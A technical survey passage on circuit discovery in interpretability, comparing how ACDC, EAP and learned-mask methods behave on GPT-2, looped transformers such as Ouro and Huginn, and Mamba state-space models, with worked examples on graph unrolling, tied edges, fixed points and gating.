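Chen and colleagues also kept the model, graph and task fixed and varied the search. They shuffled the order of the heads within each layer for ACDC, and changed the random starting point for two learned-mask methods, Edge Pruning and DiscoGP. DiscoGP looks for a "sheaf", a subgraph that can do the task with all other edges set to zero. The table gives the results for IOI in GPT-2 small. Its last two columns count the edges that appear in every circuit and those that appear in at least one.

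| Search | Accuracy | Edges per circuit | In every circuit | In at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC, corrupted values | 90.8% | 353 | 174 | 608 |
| ACDC, zeros | 87.5% | 2,195 | 302 | 6,951 |
| Edge Pruning, KL divergence | 97.0% | 499 | 226 | 787 |
| Edge Pruning, task loss | 98.7% | 320 | 35 | 644 |
| DiscoGP, 20 runs | 99.95% | 987 | 20 | 6,560 |
| DiscoGP with overlap penalty, 20 runs | 99.6% | 929 | 11 | 7,382 |

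Comparisons between methods are rough, because more runs can only shrink the set of edges that all circuits share. Comparisons within a method are more informative. With ACDC, about half of an average circuit recurred in every run when the replacement values came from corrupted prompts, but only 14% did when the values were zeros. With Edge Pruning, 45% recurred when the circuit had to match the model's whole output distribution, and 11% when it only had to do the task. Much of the variation therefore depends on what the search requires of a circuit.

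The overlap penalty in the last row discourages DiscoGP from reusing edges that earlier runs selected. Using it, Chen and colleagues found two sheaves for IOI that both score 100%, one with 1,158 edges and the other with 1,289. The sheaves share 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. The paper describes this as close to chance, although two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46 edges. The pairs of sheaves for the other eight tasks overlap by 5% to 11%.

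Changing the search method can change the circuit more than changing the task does. Li and Subramani found an overlap of only 0.23 between EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56.

Results also depend on how a method assembles its edges. In preliminary tests for *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, ACDC circuits recovered 79% to 99% of the full model's accuracy in Pythia models larger than 160M, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size recovered 2% to 15%. EAP-IG ranks edges individually, so the highest-ranked edges may not form a path from input to output.

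### A circuit with three edges

The few edges that every sheaf shares could still be the essential part of the mechanism. The 11 edges common to the IOI sheaves reach over 90% accuracy by themselves. Chen and colleagues searched these 11 for the smallest set that still works and found three: from the embedding to MLP 0, from MLP 0 to the values of head 10.7, and from head 10.7 to the output. With everything else set to zero, this chain reaches 86.7% accuracy.

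Head 10.7 is an odd choice because it works against the right answer in the full model. It probably works differently in the sheaf. Without any input to its queries and keys, the head gives the same weight to every position. "John" occurs twice in the sentence and "Mary" once, so a head that lowers the score of every name it reads would lower "John" more, leaving "Mary" with the higher score. If so, the three edges can do the task by counting names, but the full model does not necessarily do it that way.

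Removing any one of the three edges from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8% or more, but removing any two lowers it to about 31%. Removing one edge already breaks the chain, so the drop from removing a second must come from other routes that use the same edges.

No search that excluded all three edges produced an accurate sheaf for the full task. But when Chen and colleagues searched separately on sentences that name the indirect object first and sentences that name it second, they found accurate sheaves without the three edges. They conclude that no edge is indispensable. However, the narrower tasks are easier to solve without detecting which name occurs twice. If the indirect object always comes first, a circuit can score 100% by favouring the first name.

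### Resolution or non-uniqueness

One interpretation is that a circuit describes the model at a chosen resolution, so different graphs should give different circuits. This fits head 1.4 and the contrast between neurons and larger components. It fits less well with the cancelling scores, where the coarse method drops edges that matter strongly at single positions, rather than just giving a less precise version of the positional ranking. It can't explain the differences in the table, because every search there used the same model at the same resolution.

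Chen and colleagues take the rival view that several dissimilar, equally faithful circuits undermine any claim to have found *the* mechanism, though they still regard each circuit as one valid account of how the model can do the task. They also argue on theoretical grounds that if edges contribute roughly additively to an output, many different subsets of edges will have nearly the same total, and the model's decision won't change as long as the total stays on the right side of a margin. For example, if four edges contribute 3, 3, 2 and 2 to the logit difference and a total of 4 is enough, the edges can be split into two circuits that each contain one 3 and one 2.

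The claim that the circuits are "equally faithful" is weak because the accuracy test for IOI only checks which of two names gets the higher probability. A circuit can pass it while predicting very different words from the full model. In the Edge Pruning runs, a stricter requirement made the circuits much more alike. Even then, less than half of an average circuit recurred in every run, so a single list of edges should not count as the unique mechanism.

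Many different sets of edges may still implement the same algorithm. The copying experiments support this for Pythia. The question remains open for IOI, because the overlap and accuracy of two sheaves cannot show whether they implement one algorithm redundantly or two different algorithms.

Even in Pythia-1.4B, an ordinary transformer, two circuits that ACDC found on the same kind of prompt share less than 40% of their combined edges. Similarly low overlap in a looped or recurrent model would therefore not show that its graph is badly drawn, unless an ordinary transformer of similar size had clearly higher overlap under the same settings.

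## Weight sharing: when one component runs many times

A looped transformer applies the same block of layers several times in a row. In GPT-2 small, each head runs once per forward pass. If a looped model runs its block eight times, each head runs eight times with the same weights, each time reading a residual stream that the earlier loops have changed. The block repeats in depth at every token position, unlike recurrence along the text, where a layer carries a state from one token to the next.

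How we draw the graph determines whether a model that runs one component many times meets two of the five graph conditions, acyclic order and one use per node. Some looped designs also violate the conditions of additive inputs, fixed wiring or matching runs.

### Ouro and Huginn

In *Loop the Loopies!*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trace looped transformers back to the Universal Transformer, which Dehghani and colleagues proposed in 2018. Researchers have since built language models with billions of parameters on the same idea. According to *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* (2026), most of them follow the design of either Ouro or Huginn.

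Ouro runs its whole stack of layers four times, using the output of each loop as the input of the next. It is trained to predict the next token correctly after every loop. The smaller model has 24 layers and 1.4 billion parameters, and the larger has 48 layers and 2.6 billion parameters.

Huginn has 3.5 billion parameters but only eight layers. Two run once at the start, four form a core that repeats, and two run once at the end. In training, the core repeats a variable number of times, 32 on average according to *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026). The core starts from random vectors, and every repetition receives the output of the first two layers.

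*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) calls Huginn's design a re-read loop and Ouro's a carry loop, because in Ouro the prompt enters once and afterwards exists only in the looped state.

### Unrolled and folded graphs

A graph can be unrolled, with a separate node for each run of a component, or folded, with one node for all of its runs. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) uses the unrolled form for Ouro and Huginn. It numbers the layer runs of Ouro-2.6B from 0 to 191, so layer 8 in the third loop is 2 × 48 + 8 = 104.

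The two graphs differ greatly in size, for example when a block of two layers with four heads each is looped eight times. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) train models of this size on a task I describe below as graph walking.

 The task is to follow a path through a graph for a given number of steps. Assume one MLP per layer, a single input per head, and an embedding that enters only once. The unrolled model has 16 layers, and each adds five outputs to the stream. The edges into heads, into MLPs and into the output number

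$$4\sum_{k=1}^{16}\big(1+5(k-1)\big) + \sum_{k=1}^{16} 5k + (1+80) = 2{,}464 + 680 + 81 = 3{,}225.$$

The folded graph has ten components. Each can receive the embedding and the outputs of all ten, including its own output from an earlier loop, which gives 10 × 11 = 110 edges. The output node adds 11, for a total of 121. By the same rules, Ouro-1.4B has about 1.32 million unrolled edges and 167,281 folded ones, if we ignore normalisation.

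The folded graph has cycles. The MLP of layer 2 sends its output to the heads of layer 1 in the next loop, and those heads send theirs to the MLP, so ACDC cannot sort the nodes topologically. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which applies EAP-IG to reasoning models, defines its graph as acyclic, with edges that lead into later layers. In a loop, layer 1 runs both before and after layer 2, so neither is always the later layer.

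The edges of the folded graph aren't separable either, because a patched MLP feeds back into the head in the next loop. Each head also has eight outputs, so there is no single corrupted value to insert. A standard tool for recording activations can hide this problem. Wang and Reid warn that it keeps only the last loop's values and raises no error.

The unrolled graph solves both problems because each node has one output and each run of a component reads only from earlier runs. ACDC and EAP can search this graph without modification, as long as the stream is still a plain sum.

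The order of the repetitions also affects the folded graph. Gao and colleagues' Loopie models run each layer twice before moving on to the next. If our two-layer block ran each layer eight times in a row, it would still have 3,225 unrolled edges but only 96 folded ones, because layer 2 would never send anything back to layer 1. The cycles would stay within a layer, so we could at least sort the layers.

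### Normalisation between loops

These counts assume that a component's output stays in the stream unchanged. Wu and colleagues report that each loop in Ouro ends with a normalisation step. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) report in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* that Huginn normalises the stream at every layer.

GPT-2 also normalises, but it does so within the receiving node, and the raw sum continues up the residual stream. In Ouro, the normalised vector replaces the sum at the end of each loop. Suppose loop 1 produces a vector of length 10, to which head A contributed (2, 0). Dividing by the length makes A's contribution (0.2, 0). If we patch head B and the length falls to 5, A's contribution becomes (0.4, 0), although we did not touch A's edge. Every later loop then receives this altered contribution.

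One repair is to freeze the divisors at their clean values, which has the same drawback as in GPT-2. Another is to cut the graph at the loop boundaries. A boundary node collects everything in the stream at the end of a loop, normalises it and passes the result on. Each loop of the small model then has 54 edges, and eight loops have 432. The graph is exact, but no edge skips a boundary, so an experimenter can no longer patch what a head in loop 1 sends to a head in loop 3 without affecting loop 2.

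Some evidence suggests that the boundary between loops is a natural place to cut Ouro. Wang and Reid use the Jacobian lens, which averages a model's derivatives over many prompts to get a linear map from one layer to another. With the prompt "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", they could read "Italy" in the middle layers of both loop 2 and loop 3, but the linear map between these layers did not carry it from one loop to the next. They conclude that each loop converts its results into a form close to a next-token prediction, which the next loop has to encode again.

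The same repair would not work well for Huginn, which normalises the stream at every layer. We would have to cut at every layer too, so the graph would become a chain much like the one *VISIT* draws for GPT-2.

### Keeping or removing all copies together

A compromise is to search the unrolled graph but keep or remove all copies of an edge together. ACDC would patch every copy in one trial, giving each the corrupted value from the matching loop. This reduces the number of decisions to that of the folded graph, and every forward pass still runs on an acyclic graph. The counts below are derived for the small model.

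| Graph | Copies | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Unrolled | Separate | 3,225 |
| Unrolled | Tied if they span the same number of loops | 894 |
| Unrolled | All tied | 121 |
| Cut at loop boundaries | Separate | 432 |
| Cut at loop boundaries | All tied | 54 |

Tying edges does not restore ACDC's testing order, because the tied groups still form cycles in the folded graph. One would have to choose an order and perhaps repeat the search until it removes no more edges. The groups also differ in size. The edge from a layer-1 head to the layer-2 MLP has 36 copies, eight that stay within one loop and 28 that run from one loop to a later one, while an edge from the embedding to a component has eight.

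A further hazard for EAP follows from its formula. Let one mask value $c$ control all copies of an edge, and let $s^{(t)}$ be the EAP score of copy $t$. To first order, the effect of patching them all is the sum of their separate effects:

$$s_{\text{tied}} = \sum_t s^{(t)}.$$

Suppose an edge scores +0.6 in one loop and −0.5 in another. Its tied score is 0.1, so it ranks below an edge that scores 0.2 in one loop and zero elsewhere. The 0.1 is a correct estimate of the effect of patching both copies, but a search that drops the edge will miss a component with a large effect in each loop. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* found the same kind of cancellation when EAP sums scores over token positions.

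We could add absolute values instead, which gives 1.1. *Beyond Patching* (2026) does this when it combines edge scores into a score for a whole unit. The total shows that the edge matters somewhere, but it no longer estimates the effect of removing all the copies, and it tends to be higher for edges with many copies. Recording the separate scores before combining them is safer.

### Patches that fade

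Separate copies have a hazard of their own, which we can derive from a simple assumption. Suppose that a patch changes the looped state by one unit and that every later loop halves whatever change it receives. Six loops later, the change is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^6 = \tfrac{1}{64} \approx 1.6\%$$

of its original size. Now suppose that we apply the same patch in that loop and in each of the six that follow. The changes add up to

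$$1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \dots + \tfrac1{64} = \tfrac{127}{64} \approx 1.98,$$

which is 127 times as much. If the prediction flips when the total exceeds 1.5, no single patch flips it, but all seven together do.

ACDC would return an odd circuit here if it measured only whether the prediction flips. Working backwards, it would remove the copy in the last loop (total 1) and then the one before it (total 1.5). It would keep the other five, because removing any of them would push the total over 1.5. The circuit would then contain the five copies with the smallest individual effects and lack the two with the largest.

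Halving is a realistic rate for some models. If a re-read loop does not normalise the stream, Blayney and colleagues write its update as

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B e + R,$$

where $x_t$ is the state after loop $t$, $e$ is the injected input and $R$ is the non-linear part. What a component adds to the stream reaches a receiver $m$ loops later multiplied by $A^m$. The spectral radius of $A$ sets the rate at which this direct contribution eventually shrinks. Blayney and colleagues measured values of 0.45, 0.48 and 0.52 in three ordinary language models that other researchers had converted into looped ones. At those rates, about 1% to 2% remains after six loops.

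A small direct edge between distant loops doesn't show that the early loop is unimportant, because components in between can pass its information on. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) tested this on a copying task where attention reached only a few positions back, so a symbol needed several loops to reach its destination. Accuracy fell from 100% to 9% when the block could no longer read the looped state and only a linear carry connected the loops.

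Editing several of Ouro's loops together changed its answers as intended more often than editing any one of them. Wang and Reid replaced one concept with another in the model's middle layers and checked whether the answer changed accordingly. It did in 38% of 192 trials when they edited loops 2 to 4 together. The rate was 21% when they edited only loop 2, 29% for only loop 3, and 25% for only loop 4.

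When an edit to loop 2 failed, the new answer typically rose to rank 7 among all tokens by the end of that loop, then fell to rank 44 as later loops recomputed the original answer. When an edit to loop 4 failed, the original answer was already ranked first and the edit was too weak to displace it. An unrolled search could therefore find a small effect in each loop for two different reasons, neither of which is simple fading.

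In Huginn, editing only the last of three groups of repetitions worked as well as editing all three, while editing only the middle group changed 3% of answers. Wang and Reid attribute this partly to their method, because the directions they edit are valid only near the layer they were fitted for. Another of their experiments avoids this problem by replacing the input that Huginn's core re-reads with the input from another prompt, starting at various repetitions. Even when the swap began after twelve of the sixteen repetitions, the model gave the new prompt's answer in all 30 configurations they tried. In graph terms, the last few copies of the edges from the first two layers were enough to determine the answer.

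### Loops that run to a fixed point

Some loops reach a fixed point, a state $h^*$ that another pass through the block $F$ does not change, so $h^* = F(h^*)$. Bai and colleagues introduced deep equilibrium models, which build on this idea, in 2019. The size of the unrolled graph then depends on where we stop unrolling, even though the extra copies of $F$ leave the state unchanged.

Patching an edge in a single early loop reveals little in this case. If the change is small and the fixed point is stable, later loops return the state to $h^*$, and the measured effect goes to zero whatever the edge does. Patching the edge in every loop is more informative because it moves the fixed point.

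We can derive an EAP-style score for the tied edge. Let $c$ be the strength of the patch, from 0 (clean) to 1 (corrupted), so that $h^* = F(h^*, c)$. Differentiating both sides gives

$$\frac{dh^*}{dc} = J\,\frac{dh^*}{dc} + \frac{\partial F}{\partial c}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{dL}{dc} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial h^*}\,(I-J)^{-1}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial c},$$

where $J$ is the derivative of $F$ with respect to the state and $L$ is the measure. This is an implicit gradient. It needs only the fixed point, not the loops that led to it. For $F(h, c) = 0.5h + c$, the fixed point is $2c$, so raising $c$ by 1 moves it by 2. The series from the previous example approaches the same number as we add more loops.

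Like EAP, this is a linear estimate. A large patch may lead to a different fixed point or stop the loop from settling, and the gradient doesn't indicate either. The corrupted value should come from the corrupted run after it has settled. Cyclic causal models handle feedback in a related way, since their solutions are values that satisfy all the equations at once.

Whether this approach suits a model depends on the model's design. Blayney and colleagues compared each layer's state with its state after 128 repetitions. Three re-read models (Huginn, Parcae and a converted Llama) settled quickly, though each layer in the block had its own fixed point, while Ouro-1.4B kept drifting. Olszowiec and colleagues use a looser test, which counts a token as settled if the late steps are less than a quarter the size of the early ones. By that test, 98% to 100% of tokens settle in the re-read models, 93%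 to 96% in Ouro-2.6B and only 10% to 19% in Ouro-1.4B.

### Loop counts that depend on the prompt

Ouro has a learned exit gate that can end the computation after any loop, and other looped models have similar parts. The clean and corrupted runs can therefore have different numbers of loops, which breaks the condition of matching runs. Suppose the model stops after three loops on the clean prompt and five on the corrupted one. If we pair the loops from the start, the last two corrupted loops have no counterpart, and the output comes from loop 3 in the clean run and loop 5 in the corrupted run. If we pair them from the end, the first clean loop, which takes the raw prompt as input, is matched with the third corrupted one.

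The wiring is not fixed either, since the nodes of loop 4 exist on one prompt and not on the other. A patch may also change the exit decision, in which case the measured effect combines the effect of the patched value with the effect of running a different number of loops. EAP's gradient misses the effect of the changed loop count, because a very small change in the state usually leaves the number of loops the same.

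The simplest fix is to run both prompts for the same number of loops. *Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (Mu and Wang, 2026) does this with Ouro, reading its prediction after a chosen loop and ignoring the gate that normally stops the loops. Any circuit found this way leaves out the decision to stop. That may matter little for the most likely token, since Olszowiec and colleagues found that Ouro's gate fires 3.2 to 4.1 loops after that token stops changing.

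Extra loops are fairly safe in a model that has settled, but less so in Ouro. Running Ouro-1.4B for six loops instead of the four it was trained with lowered next-token accuracy from 0.605 to 0.580. Huginn's core starts from random vectors, so the clean and corrupted runs should start from the same ones. Otherwise, some of the difference between the runs would come from the random start.

### Evidence that loops repeat the same work

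Tying makes the most sense if a component does the same thing in every loop. Blayney and colleagues prove that when a layer's input changes little from one loop to the next, its attention pattern also changes little. Over eight loops, they found that a layer's attention pattern was most similar to its own pattern in other loops. This held even for Ouro, whose layers drifted at higher loop counts. Olszowiec and colleagues examined eight looped models and found no heads that changed roles, only a small shared drift in the carry loops. *Unlocking the Power of Loops in Pretrained LLMs with Loop Residuals* (2026) reports that a block's outputs in different loops are much closer to each other than to the outputs of other blocks.

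Much of this evidence concerns where heads attend. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) follows individual heads from loop to loop and treats their attention patterns as a description of routing, but not as evidence of causation on their own.

Wang and Reid compared linear maps from each layer to the end of its own loop or a nearby one, which tests more of the computation. In Huginn, maps ending at repetitions 8 and 12 had a cosine similarity of 0.9991, where 1 means the same direction. Shifting one set by a single repetition lowered this to 0.43. In Ouro, the similarity across loops ranged from 0.81 to 0.99, compared with 0.555 for random pairs.

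The repetition disappeared when Wang and Reid looked at each layer's effect on Ouro's final output. Maps for the same layer in different loops had an average similarity of 0.676, slightly below the average of 0.711 for all pairs. EAP scores use derivatives of the final output, so a head can perform the same computation in every loop and still get very different scores, because the rest of the model uses its output differently. The maps support folding for describing what a component computes, but they don't justify assuming that all its copies are equally important.

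Convergence also makes similarity easy to find. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that once a loop reaches a fixed point, all later loops must have the same derivatives and the same attribution graphs. Their agreement is not evidence about the earlier loops, in which the model did the computation. Huginn's value of 0.9991 comes from repetitions in which the state already changes little, so it is partly what we should expect from any loop that converges.

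Zhang and colleagues trained 64 small looped models that all had perfect accuracy on inputs of the lengths used in training. On longer inputs, their accuracy ranged from 0% to 100%. In the 50 models that solved enough examples to test, skipping a loop never changed a correct answer. Measures of similarity between loops did not predict which models would be accurate on longer inputs.

### Evidence that loops do different work

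Wu and colleagues tested whether the state that enters a block determines what the block does. Their model had learned to follow a path of eight steps in six loops. They froze its weights, trained a linear map to alter the state after the sixth loop, and ran one more loop. With one map, the extra loop moved one step along the path in 99.6% of cases, up from 48.2% without a map. With another map, it moved two steps in 98.2% of cases.

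The maps act on each token separately, so they can't look up the next step in the graph, and the frozen block has to do it. Much of the effect came through attention. Inserting second-layer attention patterns from the two-step run into the one-step run raised the share of two-step answers from 0.1% to 65.9%.

They also tested Ouro-2.6B, after light fine-tuning, on stories in which a letter passes from person to person. The model had to name the holder after eight transfers. With a trained map applied before each of loops 2 to 4, it answered 251 of 256 questions correctly, and without the map it answered none correctly. When they copied the attention patterns of sixteen heads in the fourth loop from the run with the map into the run without it, the model answered 248 correctly. Copying patterns from the wrong loop produced no correct answers.

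A folded node with one saved value for all loops would therefore fail here. Tied copies avoid this if each loop receives a corrupted value from the same loop. But the experiment is also evidence against assuming that an edge has the same effect every time the block runs. The block took one or two steps depending on its input, and a tied circuit cannot show that an edge matters for only one of these.

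The trained maps show what the block can do, which may differ from what it does without them. Wu and colleagues found variation in ordinary runs, where the model advanced mainly one step per loop on some paths and mainly two on others. Results also depended on training. When they rewarded one step per loop, the maps reached one-step targets in 100% of cases and two-step targets in 13.2%. When they rewarded only the final answer, the figures were 66.5% and 50.5%. *Inside the Loop* (2026) also found small models that took several steps in a single loop.

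Mu and Wang moved values from a later loop of Ouro into an earlier one. Their prompts list who has which box and what colour each box contains, followed by a question such as what colour is in Bob's box. To answer, the model has to find Bob's box and then its colour. Loop 1 failed on 42% of these questions in Ouro-1.4B and 35% in Ouro-2.6B, though it correctly answered nearly all the questions that needed only one of the two facts.

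The researchers then replaced each head's loop-1 query at the last token with the same head's query from loop 3. Among the questions that loop 1 got wrong and loop 3 got right, this corrected 90% in the smaller model and 97% in the larger one. Loop-3 queries from another question corrected 24% and 21%, close to the 25% expected by chance. In the smaller model, the correction appeared only when the researchers ranked the four possible colours, because loop 1 did not generate a colour.

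The result supports both sides. Loop 1 can use a query from loop 3, so the heads represent queries in compatible ways across loops. But the query has changed in a way that affects the answer. Tying would combine a loop in which these queries retrieve the wrong fact with one in which they retrieve the right one.

Sometimes a component does the same work in each loop, but at a later position in the text. Zhang and colleagues trained models to combine a list of permutations and give the running result at every position. When the number of loops in training equalled the length of the list, the models solved about one new position per loop. A graph that pools positions would show the same edges active in every loop. If positions have separate nodes, the active copies form a diagonal, with loop 5 at position 5 and loop 6 at position 6. A better tying rule would tie the copies along that diagonal.

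Other results suggest tying some components but not others. *SpiralFormer* (2026) studied a looped model that processes text at a different resolution in each loop, and found that the largest changes in attention were concentrated in particular heads. One could give those heads separate copies and tie the rest. But the paper labels the 40% of heads that change most as "dynamic", so this percentage doesn't show how many heads would need separate copies.

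### What researchers have run on looped language models

As of autumn 2026, nobody appears to have published a run of ACDC or EAP on a looped language model. Mu and Wang list the main ways researchers have analysed these models: reading the answer after each loop, patching between runs at the same loop, and intervening on whole loops. Zhang and colleagues say that circuit tracing, a related method that builds graphs of learned features, has not been extended to models with shared weights. *MINAR* (2026) adapts EAP and EAP-IG to graph neural networks, but not to looped language models.

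The closest experiments remove or patch chosen components. *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (2026) added a small trained adapter to Ouro that helps it follow longer chains of linked lines, then removed heads from every loop at once, which is a tied ablation of nodes. After four loops, the model's reach was 13.7 lines with three important heads removed, compared with a median of 24 with random heads removed. The same study found a head in Huginn whose attention to lines beyond the nearest link rose from 0.01 to 0.74 between repetitions 1 and 7. A tied ablation of that head would show that it matters, but not that its function changes between repetitions.

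Zhang and colleagues patched the state at one position in one loop at a time and tracked the damage through later loops. The damage spread at about the rate at which the model solved new positions. This locates the computation by loop and text position, but each patch changes the whole state at a position rather than the contribution of one head or MLP.

Experiments on edges could start with small models like those of Wu and colleagues, which need little compute. A graph of 3,225 edges is about a tenth of the size of GPT-2 small's, so an experimenter could patch every edge exactly and run ACDC with both separate and tied copies. The experimenter would also need to test an ordinary 16-layer transformer of the same width, trained on the same task, to distinguish the effects of weight sharing from ACDC's usual variation.

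## Recurrence over tokens: state-space models and recurrent networks

A recurrent network processes text one token at a time. At each token, a layer uses the same weights to combine the new input with the state from the previous token. The state has a fixed size, so the layer has to compress information from earlier tokens into it, while an attention layer can access every earlier token.

State-space models are recurrent networks whose state changes linearly from one token to the next. The best known is Mamba, which Gu and Dao introduced in 2023. It has a residual stream like GPT-2's, and researchers have run both EAP and ACDC on it.

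### Mamba's update written as a sum

Danielle and Paulo, who wrote an introduction to Mamba for interpretability researchers, find it easiest to start with an input $x_t$ that is a single number at each token $t$. The layer keeps a state $h_t$, a short list of numbers, and produces an output $y_t$:

$$h_t = \bar A_t\, h_{t-1} + \bar B_t\, x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t\, h_t + D\, x_t.$$

The decay factors in $\bar A_t$ lie between 0 and 1 and set how much of the old state survives. $\bar B_t$ sets how strongly the layer writes the new input into the state, $C_t$ sets how it reads the state, and $D$ passes the current input straight to the output. If the state starts at zero, we can substitute the update into itself until only inputs are left:

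$$y_t = D\,x_t + \sum_{k=1}^{t} C_t \Big(\prod_{i=k+1}^{t} \bar A_i\Big) \bar B_k\, x_k.$$

When $\bar A$, $\bar B$ and $C$ are held fixed, each earlier token adds its own term to the output. The factor multiplying $x_k$ acts as an attention weight, though it can be negative and the factors need not add up to one. Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, use the same sum and credit Ali and colleagues with showing that it can be displayed as an attention matrix.

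A real layer runs many of these updates in parallel, one for each channel of a wide vector. Each layer of mamba-370m, a model with 370 million parameters, has 2,048 channels with 16 state numbers each, so its state holds 32,768 numbers regardless of the text's length.

1. Normalise the stream vector and project it to two vectors of 2,048 entries, one for the main path and one for a skip path.
2. On the main path, apply a convolution, which mixes each token's value in a channel with the values at the three tokens before it.
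3. Apply the non-linear function SiLU, which multiplies a number by its own sigmoid.
4. Run the state-space update.
5. Multiply the result by the SiLU of the skip path.
6. Project the product back to 1,024 entries and add it to the residual stream.

Mamba has no attention heads or MLPs, so the obvious node is the whole layer. With that choice, it meets the five graph conditions about as well as GPT-2 does. The recurrent state stays inside its layer, so the graph has no cycles. Each layer's input is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of earlier layers, every layer runs on every prompt, and prompts of equal length line up token by token. If we use a separate node for each token, the graph also needs edges that carry the state from one token to the next.

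### A patch that changes what the model forgets

The sum above treats the gates $\bar A$, $\bar B$ and $C$ as fixed, but Mamba computes them from the input. Patching a token therefore changes both what the layer writes at that token and how long it keeps information from earlier tokens.

Take a layer with a single state number, $\bar B = C = 1$ and $D = 0$. The inputs are 4, 2 and 1, and the decay factors at the second and third tokens are both 0.5. The state goes from 4 to 0.5 × 4 + 2 = 4 and then to 0.5 × 4 + 1 = 3, so the final output is 3. Suppose that on the corrupted prompt the second token has an input of 0 and a decay factor of 1. The final output then depends on whether we patch the input or the decay factor.

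| | Decay factor stays at 0.5 | Decay factor becomes 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Second input stays at 2** | 3 | 4 |
| **Second input becomes 0** | 2 | 3 |

Patching the whole token changes both its input and its decay factor, and leaves the output at 3. The second token's contribution falls from 1 to 0, while the first token's rises from 1 to 2. ACDC would remove the edge into the second token. EAP would give that edge a score of 0, because the input's score of (0 − 2) × 0.5 = −1 and the decay factor's score of (1 − 0.5) × 2 = +1 sum to zero. Both results correctly reflect that the patch has no total effect, but they don't reveal the two effects that cancel.

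We can separate the effects by giving the layer several inputs, just as the usual graph gives an attention head separate query, key and value inputs. In the unrolled sum, $C_t$ resembles a query because it determines what token $t$ reads, while $\bar B_k$ resembles a key and $x_k$ a value. To patch one of them, software would run the layer's first steps on both the clean and corrupted streams, then use the corrupted result only for that input. The layer would still multiply these inputs together inside the node.

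The decay factor has no counterpart among attention's queries, keys and values. Corrupting it at one token rescales everything the layer stored before that token, for all later tokens. Corrupting a key at one token changes how much later tokens read from it and, through the softmax, rescales what they read from other tokens. But attention computes a separate softmax at each position, so a head can give an old token little weight at one position and much weight at the next.

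Mamba also ties forgetting to writing. A single number per channel, the step size $\Delta_t$, sets both:

$$\bar A_t = e^{-\Delta_t a}, \qquad \bar B_t = \Delta_t B_t,$$

where $a$ is a positive learned constant and both $\Delta_t$ and $B_t$ depend on the input. Let $a = \ln 2$ and $B_t = 1$, so that $\Delta_t = 1$ gives the decay factor of 0.5 in the example. Patching $\Delta$ at the second token from 1 to 0 raises the decay factor to 1 and also stops the token from writing. The output is 3 again, even though we left the input at 2. A graph that separates $\Delta$ from $x$ can therefore still hide the cancellation, and one would have to patch $\Delta$ separately in the two places where the layer uses it.

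It is unclear how often this matters in trained models. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, studied Mamba-2, in which groups of channels, called heads, share one $\Delta$. They selected the heads whose $\Delta$ rises most at the start of a text. Perturbing the input-dependent part of $\Delta$ changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while suppressing the same heads' output changed it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. This suggests that input-dependent gating contributes little to these heads' effect. But one of the two measures covers only the first eight tokens of a text, where there is hardly any older content to forget.

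The same study found another set of heads with at least as large an effect. In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, the two sets share only 13 of 254 heads. So a Mamba circuit can be as non-unique as the IOI circuits of GPT-2 small.

### Indirect object identification in Mamba

In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ran the most direct test of circuit discovery on a recurrent language model. They chose mamba-370m because it was the smallest Mamba model that did the IOI task well, with about 96% accuracy on their templates. Their prompts name three people in the first sentence and repeat two of the names in the second, so the right answer is the name that occurs only once. They found two-name prompts misleadingly easy. They corrupted prompts by changing names so that the right answer changed too.

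The graph has 50 nodes: the embedding, 48 whole layers and the output. Every node has an edge to every later one, which gives 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 edges. Since each layer adds to the residual stream, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso could patch an edge with the same formula as in GPT-2.

They scored the edges with a version of EAP that uses integrated gradients. It applies all the patches partially, raises their strength $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in several steps, and averages the gradients. Scaling the change in the patch formula by $\alpha$ gives

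$$\mathrm{in}_j^{\text{patched}} = \mathrm{in}_j - \alpha\,(o_i - o'_i).$$

The paper has a plus sign between the two outputs, apparently a misprint. With an input of 3, a clean output of 2 and a corrupted output of −1, a full patch should give 3 − 2 + (−1) = 0. The formula above gives this result at $\alpha = 1$, but the printed one gives 3 − (2 + (−1)) = 2.

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso sorted the edges by score and used a binary search to find the smallest set that reached 85% accuracy. They then ran ACDC on this smaller graph, with extra edges for parts inside each layer: the state-space update, the skip path and the slices of the convolution, each of which reads from one relative position, such as the previous token. The final circuit had 88% accuracy on held-out prompts. Accuracy rose during pruning because, at the low threshold of 0.0001, most of the edges ACDC removed had been hurting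 performance.

A separate run used positional EAP, which scores each edge at each token position. Like standard EAP, it sums scores over the entries of the stream vector, but it doesn't sum them over positions. An example prompt in the paper has 20 tokens, which gives 24,500 possible edges. Layer 39 stood out in the result. Counting from zero, 39 layers come before it, and each has a possible edge to it at five name positions. The circuit contains 184 of these 195 edges.

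### Layer 39

Other experiments, most of which don't depend on EAP, also pointed to layer 39. Patching a layer's input at one position at a time had the largest effects at layers 0 and 39. Zeroing the output of either layer was also very damaging, although one could remove about half of the layers, chosen one after another, with little loss of accuracy.

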